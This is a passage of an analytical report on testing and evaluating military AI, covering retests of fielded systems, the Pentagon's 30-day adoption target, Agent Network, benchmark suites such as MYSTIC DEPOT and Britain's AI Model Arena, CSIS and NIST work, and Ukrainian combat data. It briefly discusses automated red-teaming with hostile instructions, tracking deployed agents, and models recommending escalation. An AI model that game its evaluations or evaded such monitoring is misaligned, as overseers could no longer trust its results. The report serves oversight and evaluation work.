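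An invented example shows why repeated runs matter. In March, the naval system correctly identifies an average of 40 out of 50 practice contacts over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs. A single June run that scores 36 would be unremarkable. But if 20 June runs, each starting from a copy of the June memory, average 36, the gap is about four times its standard error, and chance is a poor explanation. The researchers cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the designs' own run-to-run noise, so published gains in this field may often be due to chance.

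Re-baselining means measuring the system's normal behaviour again while it is in service, without wiping everything it has learned. Testers can keep a frozen twin, a copy with the certified model, settings and starting memory, and periodically give both systems the same sample of live inputs. If their outputs diverge, the accumulated memory is a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't establish which system is right, since the fielded one may have learned something useful. Testers can then alter or remove individual memories and rerun the case to find which one caused the difference. If they correct that memory, they also have to check summaries and copies of it, because an outdated entry can survive alongside the corrected one.

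A moving baseline can hide a slow decline. Suppose a system gets one percentage point worse each month, and an alarm goes off if its performance falls three points from the previous month. The alarm never goes off, though the system is 12 points worse after a year. If performance is compared with a frozen copy of the original system instead, the alarm goes off in the third month.

The study has large gaps, most of which it acknowledges. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any system. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and the study covers little non-Western practice. It also leaves open how much behavioural change should trigger a retest, which is the number a command most needs for an expiry rule.

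They do not assess human supervision either. That would require experiments with people, which lay outside the documents they reviewed, and a stable measure of the system's performance for judging an operator's trust. The omission matters a good deal because armed forces usually answer doubts about such systems by saying that a human makes the decision.

### The Pentagon's thirty-day target

Retesting after every update is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's schedule for adopting AI. According to an August 2026 critique in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release, and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* also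 describes the 30-day deadline as a mandate.

The strategy, a 9 January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), is somewhat milder on this point. Hegseth directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery cadence with suppliers, so that the department can field the newest models no more than 30 days after they come out. This directive requires the department to be able to deploy a model that quickly, but not to deploy every model. The difference may be small in practice, because Hegseth makes the cadence a primary criterion for buying models and writes that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old.

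The critique is right about the board. The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including test rules that exist only in department policy. But War on the Rocks goes too far in attributing a one-month deployment mandate to the June memorandum as well. That memorandum calls for advanced models "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes, but it sets no 30-day deadline for deployment.

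Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race that the side that learns faster will win. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants operators to try new systems in the field, give feedback within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, argues that the department has never used AI to its full potential, although companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in their models.

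The argument has some merit in the hills. If the enemy changes its nets in May, the March results for version 4 are out of date whether or not the command accepts an update, and a version 5 trained on recent pictures may be the quickest remedy. If the command tests version 5 for six months, it relies on version 4 during that time.

Thirty days is enough for some retests. A test harness can run a new model on thousands of stored pictures overnight, and a timed trial with analysts might take a week. Rare failures are harder to test for, because even 60 missions without a failure, at two a day, would rule out only failure rates above about 5%. A month is therefore long enough to find out that an update has broken something, but too short to establish that the model seldom fails. A command in a hurry could at first use the new version only where an analyst has time to check every box, then extend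 its use as the record grows.

Even these short retests need staff. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The latest public test figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Outsiders cannot tell whether that gap still exists, so neither Maven's critics nor its defenders can now rely on those figures.

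Testers also need recent data. Hegseth has complained that too much data is "stranded" in separate programmes where operators and engineers cannot use it, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Sharing this data could speed up retests as well as development. The White House ordered standard methods for testing AI in its June memorandum, due in early October, but officials must review them before any publication, and no public version seems to have appeared.

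### Agent Network

Agent Network is the clearest test of how the Department of War will handle ageing evidence. It is one of the seven "pace-setting projects" in the January strategy, and the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced its launch on 25 June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The project, which the Chief Digital and AI Office leads with three regional commands, builds on work by the software companies Palantir and Lumbra.

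The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The inclusion of fielding is welcome because it extends the promise beyond acceptance. But in the announcement, the department sets no pass mark, schedule for retests or conditions for taking the agents out of service. It also doesn't say whether the agents keep memory between shifts, which largely determines how soon their test results will stop applying.

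Militaries may be unable to keep up with the monitoring. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an unnamed defence intelligence security official, not directly affiliated with the programme, who said people across the department were starting to build their own agents and called keeping track of how every agent performs a major challenge. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the difficulty is plausible because nobody can apply an expiry rule to an agent they don't know exists.

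The strategy called for initial demonstrations of the projects by early July. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The June launch therefore does not establish that anyone has used Agent Network successfully. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. Once Agent Network enters service, this simple measurement would help test the promise about commanders. If officers approve nearly everything, the agents may be very good or approval may have become a formality, and the reasons for the few rejections can help show which.

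### A rule for expiry

Richard and colleagues propose handling the remaining uncertainty through expiry conditions with assigned owners. A usable rule also needs a retest and a fallback to use until the system passes. With illustrative numbers, the rule for the second command's detector and assistant might look like this.

| Trigger | Owner | Retest | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 of the detector arrives | Project's test lead | Both versions on held-out pictures, then a timed trial with analysts | Keep flying version 4 |
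| The component list or settings differ from those tested | Drone unit's engineering officer | Replay stored footage through the whole system | Restore the tested setup |
| The monthly check finds 37 or fewer of 50 vehicles, or troops report new camouflage | Command's intelligence officer | Larger trial under captured nets | Analysts search all footage themselves |
| The assistant's average falls three points below its frozen twin's, or 30 days pass without a comparison | Senior watch officer | Twenty runs each with the current and the frozen memory | Staff choose the search areas |

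Each owner needs the authority to take the system out of use, because someone who can only write a report will be overruled when the command is busy. The supplier should not be an owner, but it must announce its updates. If updates arrive every month, the command can agree in advance which ones need only the short retest. The US Food and Drug Administration uses such plans for medical devices, approving a limited range of changes before the manufacturer makes them. Retraining on more pictures of the same trucks might qualify for the short retest, while adding a new class of vehicle would require test flights.

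The fallback needs evidence too. In the earlier trial, analysts working without the detector found 80% of the vehicles, but people who have followed its boxes for a year may do worse. The command should have them search without the detector every few weeks and record the result. It should also keep a copy of version 4 and check that it still runs on the current drone.

The time between checks depends on how much harm the command can tolerate before it notices a problem. Suppose the detector draws 200 boxes a day, and the share that reaches a commander with a wrong label rises from the permitted 5 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000, adding two wrong labels a day. With a check every 30 days, up to 60 extra wrong labels could reach the commander before anybody notices. With a weekly check, the maximum would be 14.

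During an attack, a command may have to keep using a system whose evidence has expired. The person accountable for the risk could sign a one-week extension, with a written reason and a tighter limit on use, such as fewer boxes per analyst. If the system needs a third extension, the command should find more testers or withdraw it.

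## What standard test suites exist for military AI, and how are they built?

A command that retests its detector after every update needs a suite it can run many times. The first command can use the 1,000 farmland pictures, but the second has to find or build another suite. Few suites made for military use are public. The Pentagon asked industry for a set in March 2026, Britain has a platform for comparing suppliers' models, and researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, have published a benchmark of the advice language models give in foreign-policy crises.

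### Building a suite

The builders split the mission into tasks they can measure. Suppose the second command wants to be told within ten minutes when a military vehicle enters a valley. The detector then has to find the vehicle, tell it from a civilian one, locate it to within 20 metres and report it in time. If the builders test only the first two tasks, because pictures for them are easy to get, a detector that places trucks on the wrong side of a river can still get full marks.

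Next, the builders collect cases. Six types of vehicle, three degrees of cover, four combinations of light and weather, and two cameras give 144 combinations, or 4,320 pictures at 30 per combination. If the detector finds 25 of the 30 vehicles in one combination, its true rate there could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%, so the builders can detect a large weakness in one combination but not a small one. They also need pictures without any vehicles, to count false alarms, and many separate flights, because 30 frames of one truck from one flight provide little more information than a single picture. Combat footage would be more realistic than staged flights, but the command would have to get it and establish what it shows.

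Somebody then has to record the correct answer for each picture. This is easy when the command parked the vehicles itself, because it knows what they are. Otherwise people have to label the pictures, and they make mistakes. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores about 97%, and the suite can't reliably show which of two products is better when they score 96% and 97%.

The scoring rule can decide which detector ranks first. Suppose that on the same pictures detector A misses 50 vehicles and labels 30 civilian vehicles as military, while detector B misses 75 and mislabels 15. If every error counts the same, A wins with 80 errors to B's 90. If mislabelling a civilian vehicle counts as five misses, B wins with 150 penalty points to A's 200. B ranks first whenever a mislabelled civilian vehicle counts for more than about 1.7 misses. Statisticians can't derive the right weight,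 so the command should choose it before seeing any scores.

A score also needs a baseline. One useful baseline is an open model, which anyone can download and run, because a military has little reason to buy a product that does no better than free software. Another is a group of analysts who review the same images at the pace required in service.

The last step is to check that the scores predict performance in use, and it is probably the step builders are most tempted to skip. The command could test five detectors on the suite and then fly each one over 200 of the command's own hidden vehicles. The results, again invented, might look like this.

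| Detector | Score on the suite | Vehicles found in the field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 81% |
| B | 91% | 85% |
| C | 88% | 80% |
| D | 84% | 70% |
| E | 79% | 66% |

The suite separated A, B and C from D and E well. It did not identify the best detector, and the field trial may not have either, since a four-point gap between A and B could easily be chance with 200 vehicles each. A command with these results could justify rejecting D and E on their scores, but it would need more flights to choose among the other three.

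### MYSTIC DEPOT

The Pentagon has published test guidance, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argued that it still lacked standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. MYSTIC DEPOT is a plan to fill part of that gap. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, runs it with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. They want an evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks, and they intend to use the harness in many programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*.

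For the benchmarks, officials list nearly the same steps as above, from working out requirements to validation and maintenance, and add "gaming resistance", which means that a supplier should not be able to raise its score without improving its product. Bidders have to propose how to prevent such gaming. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the baselines should come from open models and that the benchmarks must distinguish different levels of performance. If every product scored 98% on a suite, buyers could not use it to choose between them.

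The benchmarks must cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The harness must run on ordinary systems, in classified clouds and on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. A company that offers its model only over the internet would have to install a copy inside a secure system before anyone could test it there, and that copy might differ from the one its other customers use.

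In operation, the harness should take in a newly released model automatically, run the benchmarks, score the answers and write a report. It also has to do some things that ordinary benchmark software does not:

- It must simulate stress and poor communications in a way that testers can repeat. For example, a tester could make every product lose the same 30% of its incoming messages, so that none has an easier day than another.
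- It must run automated red-teaming, with hostile instructions and known patterns of attack.
- It must support tests of AI agents.
- It must let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Michael Peck, in Military Times, quotes the unit's aim of learning whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". That is the right comparison, but it can't be run overnight. Software can present the tasks and record the results, but the trial needs enough trained people to make the result reliable. Officials also ask for "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Even the wording of the instructions could create such an advantage, since a model may do better when they match the style its developer used in training.

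The harness is easier to share than the benchmarks. The same software can feed pictures to a detector and intelligence reports to a planning assistant, and commanders don't have to agree on what a good answer looks like before using it. But each mission needs its own benchmark tasks, cases and scoring rule. If money or time runs short, the government may end up with an excellent harness and few benchmarks to run on it.

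Responses were due on 24 March 2026. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us*, the unit often awards contracts of this kind within 60 to 90 days, so it might have chosen a winner by late June. Neither the unit nor the trade press seems to have announced a winner or the delivery of any part of the system. The unit could have made an award in secret, but outsiders can judge only the requirements.

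### Britain's AI Model Arena

The British platform is further along and narrower in purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025) describes a secure platform on which suppliers run their models against defence tasks. The ministry's Defence AI Centre built the arena with Advai, a British company that tests AI, and a government fund that invests in security technology. The arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry bases the tests on defence requirements such as JSP 936. It had already compared several suppliers' models in work with the Royal Navy.

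The ministry aimed to have the arena running by March 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* dates its launch to that month. By September, the ministry was using it to select suppliers. The UK Ministry of Defence's tender notice, *UK4 Notice*, opened a competition for software that recognises military objects and would run on a swarm of autonomous land drones. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a commercial tender site, gives the value as £2.5 million.

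The competition has three stages. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers run their models on a dataset in the arena. Those who progress then spend about two weeks working with military users on data that increasingly resembles the real task, and are evaluated again. A final stage of rapid development follows in early 2027. The dates are indicative, but only three days separate the first two stages, so the ministry probably expects to use the scores to choose who progresses, without much further investigation.

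A benchmark makes sense here because suppliers have to show that their software works before anyone reads a long proposal, and small companies take the same test as large ones. The ministry says that more comprehensive testing will follow before deployment. But in the same announcement it also claims that the arena will ultimately give the "same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. That seems too optimistic, because a test on stored data doesn't show how a crew uses the product in the field. The ministry's plan for a second stage with users suggests that it knows this.

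Advai (2025) calls the arena an independent "front door" to the ministry's AI challenges and criticises the usual approach, which relies on people and expensive pilots, as slow and inconsistent. The criticism is fair, but Advai has an interest in making it because it sells the alternative. Suppliers get useful feedback from the arena, although repeated feedback can help them tune a model to the arena's data.

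A screening test can also reject good products. Suppose the ministry rejects any detector that finds fewer than 80% of the 200 vehicles in a test set. A detector whose true rate is 83% would fail by chance about one time in nine. With 1,000 vehicles it would fail about one time in 200, so a larger set mostly solves this problem. A larger set doesn't help a detector built for snow in a competition that uses only summer pictures. Later trials expose weak products that passed, but nobody retests the rejected ones, so wrongful rejections go unnoticed. The ministry could check for them by sending two or three rejected models, chosen at random, to the next stage.

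### The CSIS benchmarks

In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan count studies that benchmark language models in a large public repository of research papers. The number rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence. If that share held in 2025, roughly 160 of that year's studies were about defence, most of them on cyberattacks and biological threats. The count comes from a simple search of public papers, so it leaves out any benchmarks that armed forces haven't published.

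Jensen and Atalan propose a Defense Benchmarking Suite, which universities, non-profits, companies and government would build together. It would measure "uplift", or how much better people do a task with AI than without it, in units such as decision time saved or errors avoided. The tests would take place in wargames and other simulations with poor information and several actors, using common protocols and a shared, active repository. Jensen and Atalan suggest judging a model as one would a junior staff officer, by whether it understands what the commander wants and copes with ambiguity.

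That is a good standard for a planning assistant, but applying it would take a lot of work. Experienced officers may disagree about whether a junior's plan was good, so the builders would need several judges for each answer and a rule for settling disputes. So far the suite is a proposal and a call for partners, with no results to assess.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the data company Scale AI present a test suite of 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and believes that its army could match its neighbour's in the disputed area. The model has to choose between accepting the border and quickly occupying the area to force new negotiations. Other scenarios offer a middle option, such as a threat of force or a cyber operation.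 At least two people other than the writer checked each scenario for leading language and made sure that each option was reasonable enough to be a real choice.

The researchers then swapped in different countries, which turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions. They tested seven models from the 2024 generation on these questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

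The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark has no correct answers. Experts rarely agree on the right response to a crisis. The benchmark also has no human baseline, though the researchers suggest giving the same scenarios to scholars and officials in future. A buyer can therefore learn that one model is more aggressive than another, but not whether either is too aggressive.

The large number of questions can make the evidence about escalation in general look stronger than it is, because the questions come from 100 scenarios. Each scenario appears in about 166 versions on average, with different countries. These versions help measure the effect of a country's name, but they also repeat any bad wording in the scenario.

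The country effect looks easier to interpret because only the names change, though some of it may be reasonable. The border dispute is between the United States and Mexico in one version and China and Russia in another, and a human adviser would probably also give different advice when the neighbour has nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues conclude that using off-the-shelf models for high-stakes security decisions is high risk. Their results support testing a model for such tendencies before using it, but a choice between two or three fixed options can't show how the model would advise an official who asks follow-up questions.

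The paper calls its scenarios simplifications and deliberately includes unlikely pairs of countries, such as France and Germany in a border dispute, although Jensen and Atalan's later article describes them as "real-world international crisis scenarios". Newer models have since replaced the seven tested, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer today. The method is still useful, and the researchers withheld most of the questions so that they could test later models on them.

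### NIST's guidance

A team also has to run a benchmark properly, whether it built or borrowed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, has drafted voluntary practices for this. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft, AI 800-2, covers setting objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is a civilian document about language models, so it would suit the second command's planning assistant better than its detector. NIST intends it partly for buyers and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared.

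Much of the advice concerns details that change a score, such as the wording of the instructions and the number of attempts a model gets at each question. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers welcome the draft's structure but argue that benchmarks focus too much on accuracy and too little on reliability. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety.

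Consistency shows why they object. Suppose two assistants each complete 70% of 100 planning tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70 tasks and fails on the other 30, so the command can give those 30 to a human. The second has a 70% chance on every task, each time it tries. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row on a given task is

0.7^5 = about 17%.

Both assistants have the same average score, but staff could not know in advance which of the second assistant's plans to distrust. The Princeton researchers therefore ran each task five times. They tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that accuracy had risen steadily while overall reliability had barely improved. They call the findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. They also found that errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark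 had made agents look overconfident, because agents were marked wrong when they were confident and correct.

NIST has also published a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3. As Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For version 3 of the detector, the first figure is exactly 93%. The second is an estimate. If the 1,000 pictures were independent, its margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. Now suppose they came from 50 flights with 20 pictures each, and results within a flight had a correlation of 0.2. They would then carry as much information as

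1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = about 208 independent pictures,

and the margin would grow to about 3.5 points. A supplier who beats a rival by two points on such a set has not shown much. To estimate the wider figure, NIST suggests statistical models that can also reveal more about the questions themselves, and it tried them on results from 22 language models.

These documents offer less help with building a suite from scratch. The July guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own evaluations and interpret the results. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer, with a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. A command could use this method to plan its suite, but would still have to find the trucks, nets and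 snow needed for the tests.

### What a common suite gives a buyer

The clearest gain is time. If a full field trial takes three weeks, testing twenty detectors one after another would take 60 weeks. If a suite can cut the list to four overnight, the trials would take 12 weeks. The Federation of American Scientists also expects benchmarks to make buying more efficient by screening out weak systems.

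A common suite also makes comparison fairer, since every supplier faces the same cases and scoring. But the buyer needs more than the total score. Suppose 80% of the vehicles in a suite stand in the open and 20% under cover. Detector F finds 98% in the open and 73% under cover, which gives 93% overall. Detector G finds 91% and 86%, which gives 90%. In the hills, where 70% of vehicles are under cover, the expected rates become

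F: 0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 73% = 80.5%
G: 0.30 × 91% + 0.70 × 86% = 87.5%.

A command that bought the detector with the higher score on the common suite would have bought the worse one for its own mission. A command can do this calculation itself if it has the results for each picture, and the draft of AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators consider reporting results at that level of detail.

Reweighting the results can't make up for measurements missing from the suite. A detector may process a picture in 0.04 seconds on a laboratory server but take 0.4 seconds on the drone's small computer. If a truck is visible between two trees for two seconds, the detector can process 50 pictures of it in the laboratory but only 5 in flight. The command would discover this only by installing the software on the drone. A score for the software alone also can't measure how well analysts work with it. MYSTIC DEPOT's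 planned trials with people could help measure that, if the government pays for enough of them.

Enemy action is harder to put in a suite, because the builders can include only the tricks they know about. Automated red-teaming adds variations on those tricks, but it may not produce one the enemy has yet to use, such as a new kind of net. Such gaps are more serious when every command shares the same suite. If the suite contains no thermal decoys, every command may buy a detector that nobody has tested against decoys, and an enemy who finds the weakness in one theatre can use it in all the others.

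## Can battlefield records serve as test data and as grounds for buying?

Footage from a current war shows nets, decoys and other tricks that test designers would not have thought of. Ukraine's defence ministry has turned its drone footage into a database for training and testing AI. Under a separate scheme, Ukrainian units earn credit for hits they can prove on video and spend it on equipment. The Pentagon instead holds competitions and buys from the winners.

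### The Avengers database and Britain's access to it

The database is hosted on Avengers Labs, a platform built by the team behind DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports 5 million annotated frames, which are images with objects already marked. Most come from DELTA. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* reports over 6 million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones, from daylight and thermal sensors. One frame can show several objects, so the two figures can both be right. If they describe the same data, the average frame contains about 1.2 detections.

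Britain and Ukraine signed an AI partnership in August 2026. The British government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* named three start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, for pilot projects. One project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for guarding bases. In late September the UK Ministry of Defence opened a separate competition for up to 12 companies, mainly for software that keeps drone swarms working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. Proposals must suit both countries' forces.

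The ministry expected to choose the companies within weeks. They must then pass Ukrainian export control, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). No list of chosen companies seems to have appeared by early December. The Cabinet Office announced two winners on 2 December in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, but they belong to a different scheme.

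The platform has kept growing. Denmark joined in November and may train, fine-tune and evaluate models there without direct access to the data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026) reports that an older platform for drone-interception software, whose users had trained almost 400 models, will merge into Avengers Labs.

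More than 30 Ukrainian companies train models on Avengers Labs, and three resulting products are in use at the front. This shows that the data is useful for building products, but not how well the products work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gives one performance figure for its own detection software in DELTA, which it says finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not explain how it counted "all". Nobody knows how many targets in a combat video went unnoticed, so the total is presumably the number that people found. Suppose a video shows 1,250 vehicles, people find 1,000 of them, and the software finds 700 of those. The software then scores 70%, but it has found only 56% of the vehicles in the video.

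### From combat footage to a test set

Companies use the database for both training and evaluation, so someone has to keep the training data separate from the test data. Neither government has published how the platform does this. The steps below are one workable method. Figures without a named source are invented.

Testers should sample flights first, then take a few frames from each, because a random draw of frames would favour long flights that circled one interesting target. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, spoke of millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. If the 5 million frames come from 50,000 flights, each flight supplied 100 frames on average. Testers should draw flights at random within each season, terrain and type of camera, and include flights that found nothing.

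Two people then label each frame separately, without seeing the detector's boxes, because people tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen. A third person settles disagreements. The labellers should also watch the seconds before and after the frame, since movement may reveal that what looks like a bush is a vehicle. They need the option of answering "unclear", or their guesses will be recorded as correct answers.

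Next, the testers remove near-duplicates. A drone that hovers over a parked gun for two minutes at 25 frames per second produces 3,000 almost identical pictures. Software can give each picture a short numerical fingerprint, and the testers keep one picture from each group with similar fingerprints. This method will not match pictures of the same gun taken by two drones from opposite sides, so the testers also have to compare times and coordinates.

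The riskiest step is the split between training and test data. If the testers put 10% of all frames into the test at random, a typical flight contributes about 90 frames to training and 10 to the test. The model can then get the right answer by recognising a hedge beside which it has already seen a tank. Keeping whole flights together prevents the worst of this, but three further splits are needed:

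- **By date.** The model trains on footage up to June and takes the test on footage from August onwards, so the score reflects how well it copes with later enemy methods.
- **By place.** A wreck can lie beside a road for months, and a model that trained on it in June would meet it again in August.
- **By unit.** Units have their own cameras and habits. If one unit always centres its crosshair on the target before saving a clip, the model may learn to look for the crosshair.

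A strict test uses only footage that is new in all three respects, and this uses up data quickly. Suppose 70% of the footage is from the earlier period, 80% from the units chosen for training and 80% from the places chosen for training. If these shares are independent, the training set is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 44.8% of the footage,

and the strict test set is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 1.2%.

That leaves 60,000 of the 5 million frames, from about 600 flights, which is still a good test. The remaining 54% is new in only one or two respects. Testers can use it to find out which kind of change hurts a model most, for instance by scoring the model on familiar places filmed by unfamiliar units.

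A British company can't see the footage, so only the platform's staff can check whether the training and test pictures overlap. Even they can't rule out overlap, because Ukrainian units post many strike videos online and a model may have trained on them before it reached the platform. Footage recorded after the supplier finished training is therefore the safest to test on.

### What the cameras missed

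A careful split does nothing about footage that never entered the database. Crews fly where they expect to find the enemy and save the clips that show something, so empty fields are probably scarce. This makes false alarms look rarer than they are in service. Suppose a detector spots the vehicle in 90% of frames that contain one and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty frames. On a test set in which half the frames contain a vehicle, 98% of its alarms are correct. On a patrol where only one frame in 200 contains a vehicle, the share of correct alarms is

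(0.005 × 90%) / (0.005 × 90% + 0.995 × 2%) = about 18%.

The detector behaves the same way in both cases. An analyst on the patrol would still have to dismiss four out of five alarms and might well stop looking at them.

Lost drones leave another gap in the records. When jamming cuts the video link, the recording often ends before the drone reaches anything worth labelling, and when a drone crashes, its memory card is lost too. Footage is therefore likely to be scarcest in the conditions that the British competition is about. A company could add artificial interference to clean footage, but somebody would then have to show that it resembles real jamming. To measure the gap, testers need a list of every launch, including those that returned no footage.

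The labels can also be wrong, because an annotator of combat footage usually has only the picture, and a warm patch in a thermal image may be a vehicle, a generator or a recently burnt-out wreck. The published lists of targets include no civilian vehicles. They give only examples, so the database may contain some, but a buyer who needs a detector to tell military vehicles from civilian ones should ask how many it contains.

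Mislabelled decoys can even make the better of two detectors score lower. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects labelled as tanks, of which 80 are inflatable dummies that fooled the annotators. Detector P finds 90% of everything that looks like a tank and scores 90%. Detector Q ignores all the dummies and finds 95% of the 920 real tanks, which is 874, but it scores 87.4% because the test counts the dummies as missed tanks. Testers can correct some labels with later evidence, such as a fuel fire after a strike or a report from troops who reached the spot. They can also add pictures of dummies they have set up themselves.

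Battlefield data will lack the newest countermeasures. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect troops who are still fighting. That is a good reason for a delay, but a detector that passes the test may still fail against newly introduced nets.

### Points for verified hits

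Ukraine's points scheme uses the same kind of footage, but to allocate equipment. The government launched it in 2024 as "Army of Drones: Bonus". A unit uploads video of a hit to DELTA, officials check it, and the unit receives points. It can spend them in the Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of drones, jammers and ground robots run by the government's defence technology agency. The state pays the manufacturer, which delivers to the unit.

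Officials change the point values as their priorities change, so figures published in 2025 are probably out of date, but they show how the scheme works. A destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. A rocket launcher earned up to 50. A Vampire, a heavy drone that drops bombs at night, required 43 points, three more than a destroyed tank earned. The award for killing an infantryman rose from 2 points to 6 and later to 12, while using a drone to help take a prisoner earned 120.

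These changes can affect which targets a crew pursues. Suppose a crew that spends an evening looking for a tank has a 15% chance of destroying one, which is worth 6 points on average. If it spends the evening watching a footpath instead, it kills 1.5 soldiers on average. At 2 points per soldier, the footpath is worth 3 points, so the tank is the better choice. At 6 points per soldier the footpath is worth 9, and at 12 it is worth 18, so the footpath is better.

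Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister, said that the rise from 2 points to 6 doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed within a month. The incentive probably had some effect, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate it from a change in Russian tactics, a larger supply of drones, or crews uploading hits they previously wouldn't have bothered to report. Some soldiers told the BBC in 2025 that units spent too much time arguing over who should get the points, and that some struck vehicles that were already disabled to claim points for them. The second complaint is a small example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

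The tariff also affects the test data, because crews film the targets they hunt. If crews switch from tanks to infantry in March, a test set built from April's footage will contain more people on foot and fewer tanks. A detector's overall score could then rise or fall even though the software hasn't changed. Anyone who builds a test from DELTA footage should keep a dated copy of the tariff with the test.

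For a buyer, the scheme's most useful product is the list of what units order. Crews who spend their own points on a drone have a strong reason to choose well, and a repeat order after a month of use is better evidence than a brochure. But they may also reorder a drone because it is cheap or a better one is out of stock.

Counts of verified hits are harder to use, because the points record leaves out the launches that failed. Suppose units launched 1,000 of drone A and got 300 verified hits, and launched 400 of drone B and got 180. B has the higher hit rate, 45% compared with 30%, but A would look better to a buyer who saw only the hit counts.

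Those rates could still mislead, because the best crews earn the most points and buy the most equipment. Suppose good crews hit their target half the time with any drone and ordinary crews hit it 20% of the time. If good crews make 80% of the flights with B but only 20% of the flights with A, the expected hit rates are

A: 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 20% = 26%
B: 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 20% = 44%.

The whole difference comes from the pilots. A buyer could largely remove it by comparing each crew's results with the two drones, provided the crews log every launch and use both drones for similar missions. Ukraine probably has enough data to do this, since the ministry says DELTA records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day.

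### The American Gauntlets

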